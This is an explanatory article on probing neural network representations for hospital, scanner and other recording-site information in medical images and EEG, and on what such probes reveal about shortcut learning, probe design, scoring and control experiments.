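# Probing neural networks for recording-site and other nuisance information, and what the results say about shortcuts

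## What is a recording-site shortcut, and what is a probe meant to reveal about it?

Neural networks that analyse medical scans, tissue slides, brain recordings or photographs often carry information about where the data was recorded and with what equipment. A recording-site shortcut arises when a network's answer depends on the site or equipment because it happened to correlate with the correct answer in the training data. The shortcut works at the hospitals that supplied the training data but fails where that correlation is absent. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to measure how well they predict the recording site.

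Take a network that is to detect lung disease on chest X-rays, with training images from two hospitals. Hospital A treats mostly very sick inpatients, and 30% of its images show the disease. Hospital B is largely an outpatient clinic, and there the figure is 2%. (The hospitals and the figures are invented.)

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual design of a disease-detection network. A long series of layers, the encoder f, transforms the pixel values of an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called the representation (or embedding). The last layer, the head, then predicts, say, the probability of disease by computing a score w·z + b, where w holds one weight for each number in z. In DenseNet-121, their main network, z has 1,024 entries. None of them is labelled "fluid around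 the lung" or "hospital A", so finding out what information z contains takes a further experiment.

In that experiment, researchers first freeze the encoder, fixing its weights so that further training cannot change them. They then replace the disease head with a new one and train it to predict the hospital from z. Frozen encoders are also common in practice. A foundation model, for example, is an encoder that its developers pretrain on large, general datasets and others reuse for many tasks, often frozen. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that freezing preserves whatever oddities the representation already has.

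The usual score for a disease head, and often for a probe, is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the two-hospital case, nearly all diseased images come from A and more than half of the healthy ones from B. If both hospitals supply equally many images, a rule that ranks every image from A above every image from B, and treats images from the same hospital as tied, reaches an AUROC of about 0.76 without any information about lungs.

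*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of such rules. In its toy example, a small network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to chance when the positions vary, because it learned a rule about location. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Nothing in the images marks shape as the intended rule, and a test set with the same arrangement cannot distinguish between the three. Testing on held-out images from hospitals A and B has the same weakness.

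Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the shortcut opportunity, which lies in the data, from the decision rule that a network learns. A correlation between hospital and disease is an opportunity, but a given network may not use it. Most of the difficulty in interpreting site probes comes from determining whether it does.

### How the recording site gets into the data

In this literature, "site" means the place where the data were recorded and whatever comes with it, including the device, its settings, the processing software, the staff's habits and the patients who live nearby.

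In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scanner's hardware and settings affect the noise, contrast and resolution of the image, so even very similar scanners produce images that can be told apart. In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) used brain scans of 592 people, half from the Cambridge study Cam-CAN and half from UK Biobank, with the two groups matched on age and sex. Both studies had used Siemens scanners of the same field strength with very similar protocols. The team removed the skull from the images, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains to a common template and standardised the intensities. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) still identified the source study with 97% to 99% accuracy, where chance was 50%, although the differences were not obvious to the eye. Closer alignment made the source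 easier to identify, possibly because resampling the image leaves its own traces.

Tissue slides acquire site-specific features as laboratories prepare and scan them. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) describe several sources in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. Freezing and formalin fixation leave different artefacts. The colour of the two standard stains depends on their formulation and how long the technician applies them. The digital image also depends on the scanner's calibration, magnification and file compression.

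An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and hospitals differ in the number and placement of electrodes and in how often the amplifier samples the signal. The three sites in *Frequency-Specific EEG burst dynamics in Parkinson's Disease and freezing of gait* had 64, 96 and 32 channels, with 500 samples per second at two sites and 2,000 at the third; the researchers kept only the 11 channels that all three shared. Recordings also pick up interference from mains electricity, which *A Novel Method for Reducing the Effect of Tonic Muscle Activity* describes as a sine wave at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country, plus its harmonics. The frequency is therefore a clue to the country. The strength of the interference depends on the room. To reduce it, *Considerations and procedures for acquiring EEG as part of multi-site studies* recommends switching off the overhead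 lights, untangling looped cables and keeping the amplifier at least 1.5 metres from any socket.

Filtering out the mains frequency does not remove information about the site. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) restricted recordings from two datasets to 0.5–40 Hz and standardised the scale of each segment. A probe on REVE, a frozen EEG encoder, still told the datasets apart with an AUROC above 0.999. The datasets differed in device, electrode layout, preprocessing, population and mix of illnesses. These variables are confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data and their effects cannot be separated there, so the score cannot show which of them the probe detected.

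For photographs, the equivalent of the recording site is the camera. Ramos and colleagues list its make and model, its exposure, aperture and light sensitivity settings, and later software processing such as sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression. Many of these differences are too subtle for people to see, yet the team recovered them at rates well above chance from the representations of frozen general-purpose image encoders.

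### Why site goes together with diagnosis

The traces a scanner leaves in its images can serve as a shortcut when different scanners are used on different mixes of patients. Patient mixes usually do differ, because hospitals specialise and serve different populations. Howard and colleagues compared the institutions that contributed slides to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that much of digital pathology depends on. Cancer stage differed by institution in all six cancers they examined. Among the larger contributors of breast cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years.

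A study's design can tie diagnosis completely to recording site. In *Disordered descent into sleep*, all the patients' EEGs come from a sleep clinic at King's College London and all the healthy controls' come from an archive in Montreal. The researchers applied the same filters and sampling rate to both groups, but they acknowledge that site and diagnosis remain collinear, meaning that either one determines the other. Filtering can reduce the technical differences, but no analysis of those recordings alone can establish how much of any remaining difference is due to the illness.

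The 2019 brain-scan comparison by Glocker and colleagues shows how such a link can inflate a test score. When Cam-CAN and UK Biobank had equal proportions of women, a random forest predicted a person's sex from the scan with 79.7% accuracy. When the team used only women from Cam-CAN and only men from UK Biobank, accuracy rose to 99.0%, although sex was no more visible in the scans. The same kind of classifier could identify the source study at about that rate. A classifier trained on UK Biobank and tested on Cam-CAN, where the scanner no longer varied with sex, was right 62.2% of the time.

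### The chest X-ray case

The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, or both, and used images from Indiana University's hospitals as the outside test. Separately, they trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from.

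| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia | Hospital correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 99.98% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% | 95.59% |

The gap in prevalence comes from differences in both patients and labels. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. The labels also differed because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

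Sorting the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The calculation is the same as for hospitals A and B. Given the test set sizes and overall prevalences, if a random pneumonia case is paired with a random negative case, the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the negative case from the NIH in roughly 73% of pairs. Sorting by hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly.

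The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images and 0.815 at Indiana. The drop came largely from losing comparisons between images from different hospitals, which had raised the pooled score. On images from a single hospital, the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both below its Indiana result. Not all of the gain from cross-hospital comparisons requires a learned shortcut, because a network trained at Mount Sinai alone, with no contrast between hospital systems to learn from, already reached 0.862 on the pooled images.

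A controlled version of the experiment gives better evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With a 5% rate at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683, so the effect does not depend on Mount Sinai's patients being sicker. The correlation between hospital and pneumonia itself changed what the networks learned. The size of the drop at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals for its scores are wide and overlap.

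The most conspicuous clue to an image's hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right, but the hospital-naming network could identify the hospital without it. The team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error. The two used machines from different manufacturers and had pneumonia rates of 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively. Training and deploying a model at one hospital therefore does not rule out shortcuts of this kind.

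The near-perfect figures come from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify hospitals from the images, although Geirhos and colleagues retell this case as one in which the pneumonia model itself had learned to do so. Those figures show that the hospital is recoverable from an X-ray, but they do not measure how much hospital information remains in the representation of a network trained to find pneumonia. *Biased data, biased AI* reports a measurement of information in representations, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. It used the representations from two existing networks to predict which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a slide. Accuracy was 70% for a network pretrained on non-medical images and over 86% for one trained to classify cancer types.

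### Four separate claims

Discussions of site shortcuts often slide between four statements. For the two-hospital classifier they are:

1. **Presence in the input:** the X-rays from A and B differ in ways that would allow some classifier to tell them apart.
2. **Decodability from the representation:** a stated kind of probe can predict the hospital from z on images it has not seen before.
3. **Use:** the disease prediction would change if the site information changed and everything else stayed the same.
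4. **Harm:** that use makes the predictions worse for some patients or at some hospitals.

The second claim implies the first, since the encoder computes z only from the image. The first does not imply the second, because an encoder can discard what distinguishes the hospitals. Most of the dispute concerns the gap between the second claim and the third. A probe learns its own weights on z, so it can identify the hospital even if the disease head's weights give that information no influence on the result. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) therefore treats site information in a representation as a prerequisite for a shortcut, not as proof of one.

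Using a shortcut also doesn't always harm a network's performance. Relying on the hospital would raise the score on the pooled test images of Zech and colleagues, and would keep doing so as long as the same hospitals kept the same mix of patients. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can have other causes. The network trained only on NIH images fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, although its training data contained no difference between hospital systems for it to exploit.

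A shortcut can cause harm without lowering a network's measured accuracy. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss a patient in the emergency department who has not yet had a tube inserted.

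## How is a probe for recording site built and scored?

Site probes adapt a method first used to study image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and measured how accurately it predicted the object in a picture. These probes do not change the network. In the image network ResNet-50, their error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. The method works with any label, so a site probe is trained the same way, but to predict the hospital instead of the object.

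### From a recording to a vector

Researchers freeze the encoder, run each recording through it once, save the chosen layer's outputs, and train the probe only on those outputs. If training the probe could also change the encoder, the score would measure the altered encoder instead of the original.

The choice of layer can change the result. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed five depths of a brain MRI encoder that had been pretrained on about 41,000 UK Biobank scans. The probes used scans from six sites in ABIDE-I and six different sites in ABIDE-II, two collections for autism research. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction.

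| Depth | Numbers in the vector | Site (ABIDE-I) | Best of age, sex and diagnosis (ABIDE-I) | Site (ABIDE-II) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 48 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 96 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 192 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 384 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 5 (deepest) | 768 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

On ABIDE-I the site score rises with depth, while the best score for a patient characteristic peaks in the middle layers. On ABIDE-II the site score levels off after the third depth. Part of the rise may come from the longer vectors, which give the probe more inputs. A probe meant to test whether a disease head could rely on the site should be trained on the layer that feeds that head.

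A layer usually produces a separate vector for each region of the image, and together these can be too large to handle. The early layers of Inception v3, another network that Alain and Bengio probed, produce a few million numbers per image, so the weights of a single probe would take up several gigabytes. They suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the numbers or averaging over the regions (pooling). Rahbar used pooling. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, often provide a class token, an extra vector that collects information from all the patches. Averaging discards position and can dilute a clue in one small corner of the image, so a low score after pooling applies only to the pooled vector.

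### Splitting, scaling and fitting

Next, researchers divide the recordings into a training set and a test set, keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same set. If one patient's chest X-rays were in both sets, a probe could learn to link that patient's anatomy or pacemaker to a hospital and use that link to identify the hospital in the test. Its score would then overstate how well it works on new patients. The same problem arises when probing for patient characteristics such as sex and race, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They had 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients and split the patients, not the images, in the ratio 70:15:15. Every site also has to appear in both sets, because a classifier cannot identify a hospital that was missing from its training data.

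The numbers in z can have very different scales, so researchers standardise each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compute both from the training recordings only, so that nothing about the test set leaks into the fit. They use the same mean and standard deviation for every site, because standardising each site separately would remove some of the difference the probe is supposed to measure.

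The most common probe is logistic regression. For K sites it computes

p(s | z) = softmax(Wz + b),

where W holds one row of weights per site and b one constant per site. The softmax function turns the K resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training looks for the W and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(sᵢ | zᵢ) + λ‖W‖²,

where the sum runs over the N training recordings and sᵢ is the true site of recording i.

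The first term is the cross-entropy, which measures how little probability the probe gave to the correct site. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A probe that gives the correct hospital a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits on that recording. At 50% the loss is 1 bit, and at 1% it is 6.6 bits. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing its figure by 0.693 converts it to bits. The second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. As Alain and Bengio note, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Poor optimisation is therefore unlikely to explain a linear probe's low score.

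Probes need regularisation and held-out data because the vectors are long and medical datasets are often small. Rahbar trained on 70% of the 546 people in ABIDE-I, about 382, and had 768 numbers for each person at the deepest layer. When there are more numbers per person than people, a linear rule can almost always fit any training labels, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training data would therefore not show that the representation contains the site.

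### Turning predictions into a score

Plain accuracy is misleading when some sites supply more data than others. In the pooled chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, 73% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images came from the NIH, so a classifier that labeled every image "NIH" would be right 73% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies computed separately for each site, so the same classifier would score 50%.

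Guessing still gives a higher balanced accuracy with two sites than with six. Rahbar corrects for this with

d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

and sets negative values to 0. A balanced accuracy of 0.90 becomes 0.80 with two sites and 0.88 with six. For two sites, many researchers report the AUROC instead, which needs no threshold and does not change with the proportion of recordings from each site. A "0.9" on one of these scales is not equivalent to a "0.9" on another.

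### Linear probes and the alternatives

Logistic regression draws flat boundaries between the sites, so comparing it with a small neural network, which can draw curved ones, shows whether curved boundaries separate the sites better. Rahbar repeated every probe with a network that had one hidden layer of 64 units. The extra flexibility made almost no difference on ABIDE-I, where the network's site scores were within 0.02 of the linear ones at every depth.

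Other probes rely on distances between vectors. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training vectors from each site and assigns a new recording to the site with the closest average. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training vectors closest to the new one and takes a majority vote of their sites. Neither method learns which numbers in z matter. They work well when the site accounts for much of the distance between recordings, and poorly when differences in tissue or anatomy account for far more of it. A linear probe can put all its weight on the few directions that distinguish the sites, even if those directions contribute little to the overall distance.

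In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024), Kömen, Dippel and colleagues used all of these except the neural network on patches of lung cancer slides from five sources. For most of the foundation models they tested, the linear probe identified the source with over 90% accuracy and the distance-based classifiers with over 75%, compared with about 20% for guessing. They then applied stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides to a common standard. The distance-based classifiers' scores fell more than the linear probe's, which stayed above 80% for most models. Kömen and colleagues infer that the adjustment removes the dominant part of the site signal but leaves subtler traces that a linear probe can still detect.

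A low nearest-neighbour score is therefore weak evidence that site information is absent, but it matters for applications that rely on distances, such as clustering or searching for similar cases. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, also found lower scores with three nearest neighbours than with logistic regression, which predicted the medical centre with up to 99.3% accuracy. The nearest-neighbour scores separated the ten foundation models more clearly, because nearly all the logistic regression scores were close to the maximum.

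A linear probe can fail even when z contains information about the recording site. Suppose z has two entries that have the same sign in every recording from hospital A and opposite signs in every recording from hospital B, and all four sign combinations are equally common. No straight line separates the hospitals, so a linear probe does little better than guessing, but a small neural network can learn the rule easily.

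Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) produced such a case in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, with a neural network as its output stage. The output stage was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same internal numbers was right about 20% of the time. In a medical example, Kim and colleagues subtracted from each X-ray's representation the part that a linear regression could predict from the patient's sex, and did the same for race. A small neural network could still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91.

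How much such hidden information matters depends on what comes after the layer. If the next step is a linear disease head and the average z is the same at every site, the head's average score is also the same at every site, although its spread can differ. A linear probe on the head's input therefore comes close to testing what the head could use. A failed linear probe at an earlier layer is much less reassuring, because later layers can turn a curved boundary between sites into a flat one.

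A probe's accuracy also depends on how the label is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a network that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62% to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the categories were "my disc" and "your disc". For recording site, the label might be the hospital, the scanner model or the ward. A probe may identify the scanner model easily but distinguish poorly between two hospitals with identical scanners.

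### What the loss means in bits

The cross-entropy on held-out recordings also gives a lower limit on how much information about the site the representation contains. Before z is known, the uncertainty about the site S is its entropy, H(S). This is 1 bit for two equally common sites, 2.58 bits for six, and 0.85 bits for the unequal mix of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The mutual information, I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), is the average reduction in that uncertainty once z is known. It can't be calculated directly because H(S|Z) depends on the true probability of each site given z, which is unknown.

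Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive a bound for probes of language models that applies equally well to site. The expected cross-entropy of any probe equals H(S|Z) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(S|Z), which gives

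I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − (the probe's expected cross-entropy).

If two sites are equally common and the probe's cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the representation contains at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about the site, out of a possible 1. The remaining 0.3 bits may be true uncertainty or a weakness of the probe, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which. The bound depends on the expected loss on new recordings, which researchers estimate from the test set, so the 0.7 bits also has a margin of error. The training-set loss would be too low and overstate the information.

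The bound also depends on how closely the probe's probabilities match how often it is right, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two sites are equally common and a probe identifies the site correctly for 90% of recordings. If it always gives its chosen site a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.53 bits. If it makes the same choices but always gives them a probability of 99.9%, its errors are penalized so heavily that the cross-entropy rises to almost exactly 1 bit and the bound falls to nearly zero, although the accuracy and the representation are unchanged.

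Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. Many researchers instead prefer simple probes because they worry that a complex probe might learn the task itself rather than reveal what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no difference between the two in terms of mutual information.

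An encoder computes z from the input alone, so it cannot add information about the site. If it also gives every input a different representation, it loses none. As they point out, their argument then implies that z contains exactly as much information about the hospital as the original image does, whatever the encoder has learned, so comparing layers by this measure would be pointless. Alain and Bengio use a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw code to show that the measure ignores how easily information can be used. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would need the photograph to recognize the danger in time to escape.

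Usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, takes this difference into account. It counts only what a stated family of predictors, V, can extract. For a site probe, V might be all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. In the notation of this section,

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z),

where H_V(S|Z) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach with z, and H_V(S) is the lowest that it can reach without z. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can only raise H_V(S|Z). In the example with matching and opposite signs, usable information is zero for linear classifiers and 1 bit for a family that includes the right neural network.

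Processing cannot increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message makes it far more useful to a reader without changing its total information. A deep layer can therefore have a higher site score than the layer before it, even though it has no more total information about site. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on this idea and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

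The choice of probe depends on the question. A claim that nobody could recover the hospital from a set of shared representations should be tested with the strongest probes available. If the worry is that a linear disease head might pick up the hospital, a linear probe is more relevant. More flexible probes also need more data. Xu and colleagues derive an error bound for finite-sample estimates that grows with the complexity of the probe family and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. With a few hundred recordings, a large neural network may overfit and score below logistic regression even if the site information is nonlinear.

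### How precise is the score?

Suppose a probe correctly classifies the recording site for 90% of 200 independent test recordings. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 4 points, either way, from roughly 86% to 94%. A two-point difference between encoders on a test set of this size could easily be due to chance.

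The interval is wider if recordings share patients. If the 200 recordings include four from each of 50 patients, and the probe is always right or always wrong about all four, the test set effectively has only 50 independent observations and the margin doubles to about 8 points. In practice the margin lies between about 4 and 8 points, depending on how similar a patient's recordings are. Researchers can estimate it with a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole patients and recalculates the score.

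Tissue slide datasets can have far more patches than patients. Kömen and colleagues drew roughly 50,000 patches from each of five lung cancer sources, but from only 210 patients in total. A 30% test set would hold about 75,000 patches from about 63 patients. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives a margin of 0.2 points if every patch counts as independent, and 7 points if only patients count as independent.

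Very high scores need a different calculation, because the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width when the probe makes no errors. In that case, a common rule of thumb is to take 3 divided by the number of independent recordings as the upper limit on the true error rate. If the probe classifies all 200 of 200 recordings correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

These intervals treat the trained probe as fixed, but a different split of the data would also have produced a different probe. Rahbar repeated the main analyses on 50 random splits, and the middle 90% of the site scores on ABIDE-I lay within 0.03 to 0.05 of the average. A single split can be misleading for weaker signals. On one split, autism diagnosis scored 0.241 with one encoder and 0.084 with another of the same architecture, but the difference was only 0.023 when averaged over 50 splits.

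### What counts as a high score?

A probe's score needs at least two reference points. One is the score from predicting without the recording, by guessing the site or, for a continuous variable such as age, giving the average. The other is the score of a network with every layer trained to predict the variable.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe on its last internal layer to predict the patient's age. The probe was wrong by 11.9 years on average. Giving every patient the average age of the training set produced an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained directly on age had an error of 6.4 years. A statistical test left little doubt that the probe beat chance, but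 it reduced the error by only about a quarter as much as the network trained directly on age did.

For site, Zech and colleagues' network, which identifies hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, provides the same kind of upper reference. If a linear probe on a pneumonia network's representation reached only 80% on the same images, the representation would have lost much of the site information or would hold it in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract. A probe on an encoder with much broader pretraining could exceed this reference, because the reference depends on the network's design and how much data it had.

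Comparisons with chance and with a model trained directly to predict site show how high the probe's score is, but not what produced it. To find the source, researchers rerun the probe with shuffled site labels, with an untrained encoder, or with only the diagnosis as input.

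## What else could produce a high or low probe score?

Each of these reruns changes only one part of the experiment, so that a given explanation of the score predicts a specific result. For example, if a probe's score comes from memorisation, the probe should score almost as well on labels that the researchers made up.

### Memorised labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to test probes on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its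 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large network does so well on the random tags that its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Making the network much smaller helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help reliably, though it was the most popular way to restrain such probes.

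*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a probe's score on a control task with random labels reflects only the probe's capacity. A word's vector usually identifies the word, so the representation can contain the information needed to predict even random labels, and part of the control score comes from that information. The paper's own probe reached 74.5% on such a task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

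For site probes, the more important point is that memorisation raises a test score only if something recurs between the training and test sets. Words recur, and Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy is limited by the share of test words that also occur in training. The closest counterpart of a word in medical data is a patient. Suppose researchers assign each patient an invented hospital at random and keep each patient's recordings on one side of the split. Every probe should then score at about chance, however large it is, because the training data contain no information about the test patients' invented labels. A score clearly above chance would point to a faulty split, such as duplicate recordings or one person registered under two numbers. (The same overlap can inflate a probe for diagnosis.)

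Some datasets lack the information needed to split recordings by patient. CAUEEG, a collection of EEGs from Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul, has 1,379 recordings from 1,155 patients but no public patient identifiers. For its dementia task, the creators published a list that lets users remove 65 of the 237 held-out recordings to avoid patient overlap.

### Shuffled labels and unequal classes

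A broader check is to shuffle the real site labels among the recordings, refit the whole pipeline, and repeat this many times. The resulting scores show what the procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the recordings. If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. When patients have several recordings, the labels should be shuffled among patients, so that all of a patient's recordings get the same label.

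Marzieh Zare used this control, among others, in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*. The study covered five pretrained EEG encoders: REVE, BIOT, CBraMod, EEGMamba and LaBraM. A linear probe had to distinguish 1,187 CAUEEG recordings from recordings of 88 people in ds004504, a public dataset that includes people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy controls. REVE's vectors had 38,912 entries, far more than the number of recordings, so it was reasonable to suspect that the probe could find a pattern in any data.

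The AUROC was 1.000 for all five encoders. It stayed at 1.000 after Zare compressed each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and was fitted only on the training data. With shuffled dataset labels, the encoders' average scores fell to between 0.488 and 0.506.

The two datasets were very unequal in size. To rule out an effect of the imbalance on the fit, Zare repeated the comparison ten times, each time using 88 randomly drawn CAUEEG recordings and the 88 from ds004504. The AUROC was still 1.000.

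Patient overlap can't explain this result either, and we can tell this without CAUEEG's patient identifiers. The full collection has 224 more recordings than patients, so at most 224 patients have more than one recording and at least 931 have exactly one. A probe that relied on recognising patients would have failed on many of the patients with only one recording.

### What an untrained encoder can do

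These checks don't show whether pretraining affected the score. To find out, researchers run the same probe on an encoder with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network still combines the input values in many ways, and a probe can pick out the combinations that happen to separate the sites.

On the ABIDE-I brain scans, Rahbar obtained a site score of 0.956 from the deepest layer of an untrained encoder. The same architecture scored 0.948 after pretraining on brain MRI and 0.926 after pretraining on CT scans. Untrained versions of two other architectures also scored above 0.9 on average. Rahbar then removed the encoder and trained the probe directly on scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 grids (1,728 values each), which gave a score of 0.95. Coarse properties of the scans therefore contained the site information, and pretraining was not needed to make it decodable. The experiment included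 only two pretrained encoders, both from one family, so it does not rule out that pretraining sometimes adds site information.

If an untrained encoder matches a pretrained one, pretraining was unnecessary for the score, but the two may still represent the variable differently. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

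Zare compared pretrained and random encoders on clinical tasks:

| Task | Encoder | Pretrained AUROC | Random AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 |

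REVE scored higher with pretrained weights on two tasks and lower on the third, which used CAUEEG. For BIOT, the 95% confidence intervals of both differences include zero. The comparison therefore has to be repeated for each task and encoder.

Beating a random encoder is also a fairly weak test. In separating the two dementias, pretrained REVE scored 19.3 percentage points above its random version but only 9.6 points above a classifier using simple hand-designed EEG features, such as the power in each frequency band. The interval for the second difference, −3.2 to 23.4 points, includes zero. Zare did not run random encoders on the dataset-membership probe, so we can't tell from this study how much pretraining contributed to the perfect scores there.

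### When the diagnosis identifies the hospital

A site probe can also succeed without detecting anything about the equipment. Suppose that hospitals A and B supply the same number of recordings, that 80% of A's patients and 20% of B's have the disease, and that the representation contains only a perfect diagnosis.

If 80% of hospital A's patients are diseased and 80% of hospital B's are healthy, a probe that predicts "A" for every diseased patient and "B" for every healthy one is right 80% of the time. Its AUROC is also 0.80. If we draw one patient from each hospital, the patient from A is diseased and the patient from B is healthy in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, which the probe ranks correctly. In another 32% of pairs, both patients have the same diagnosis, and these ties count half. The total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

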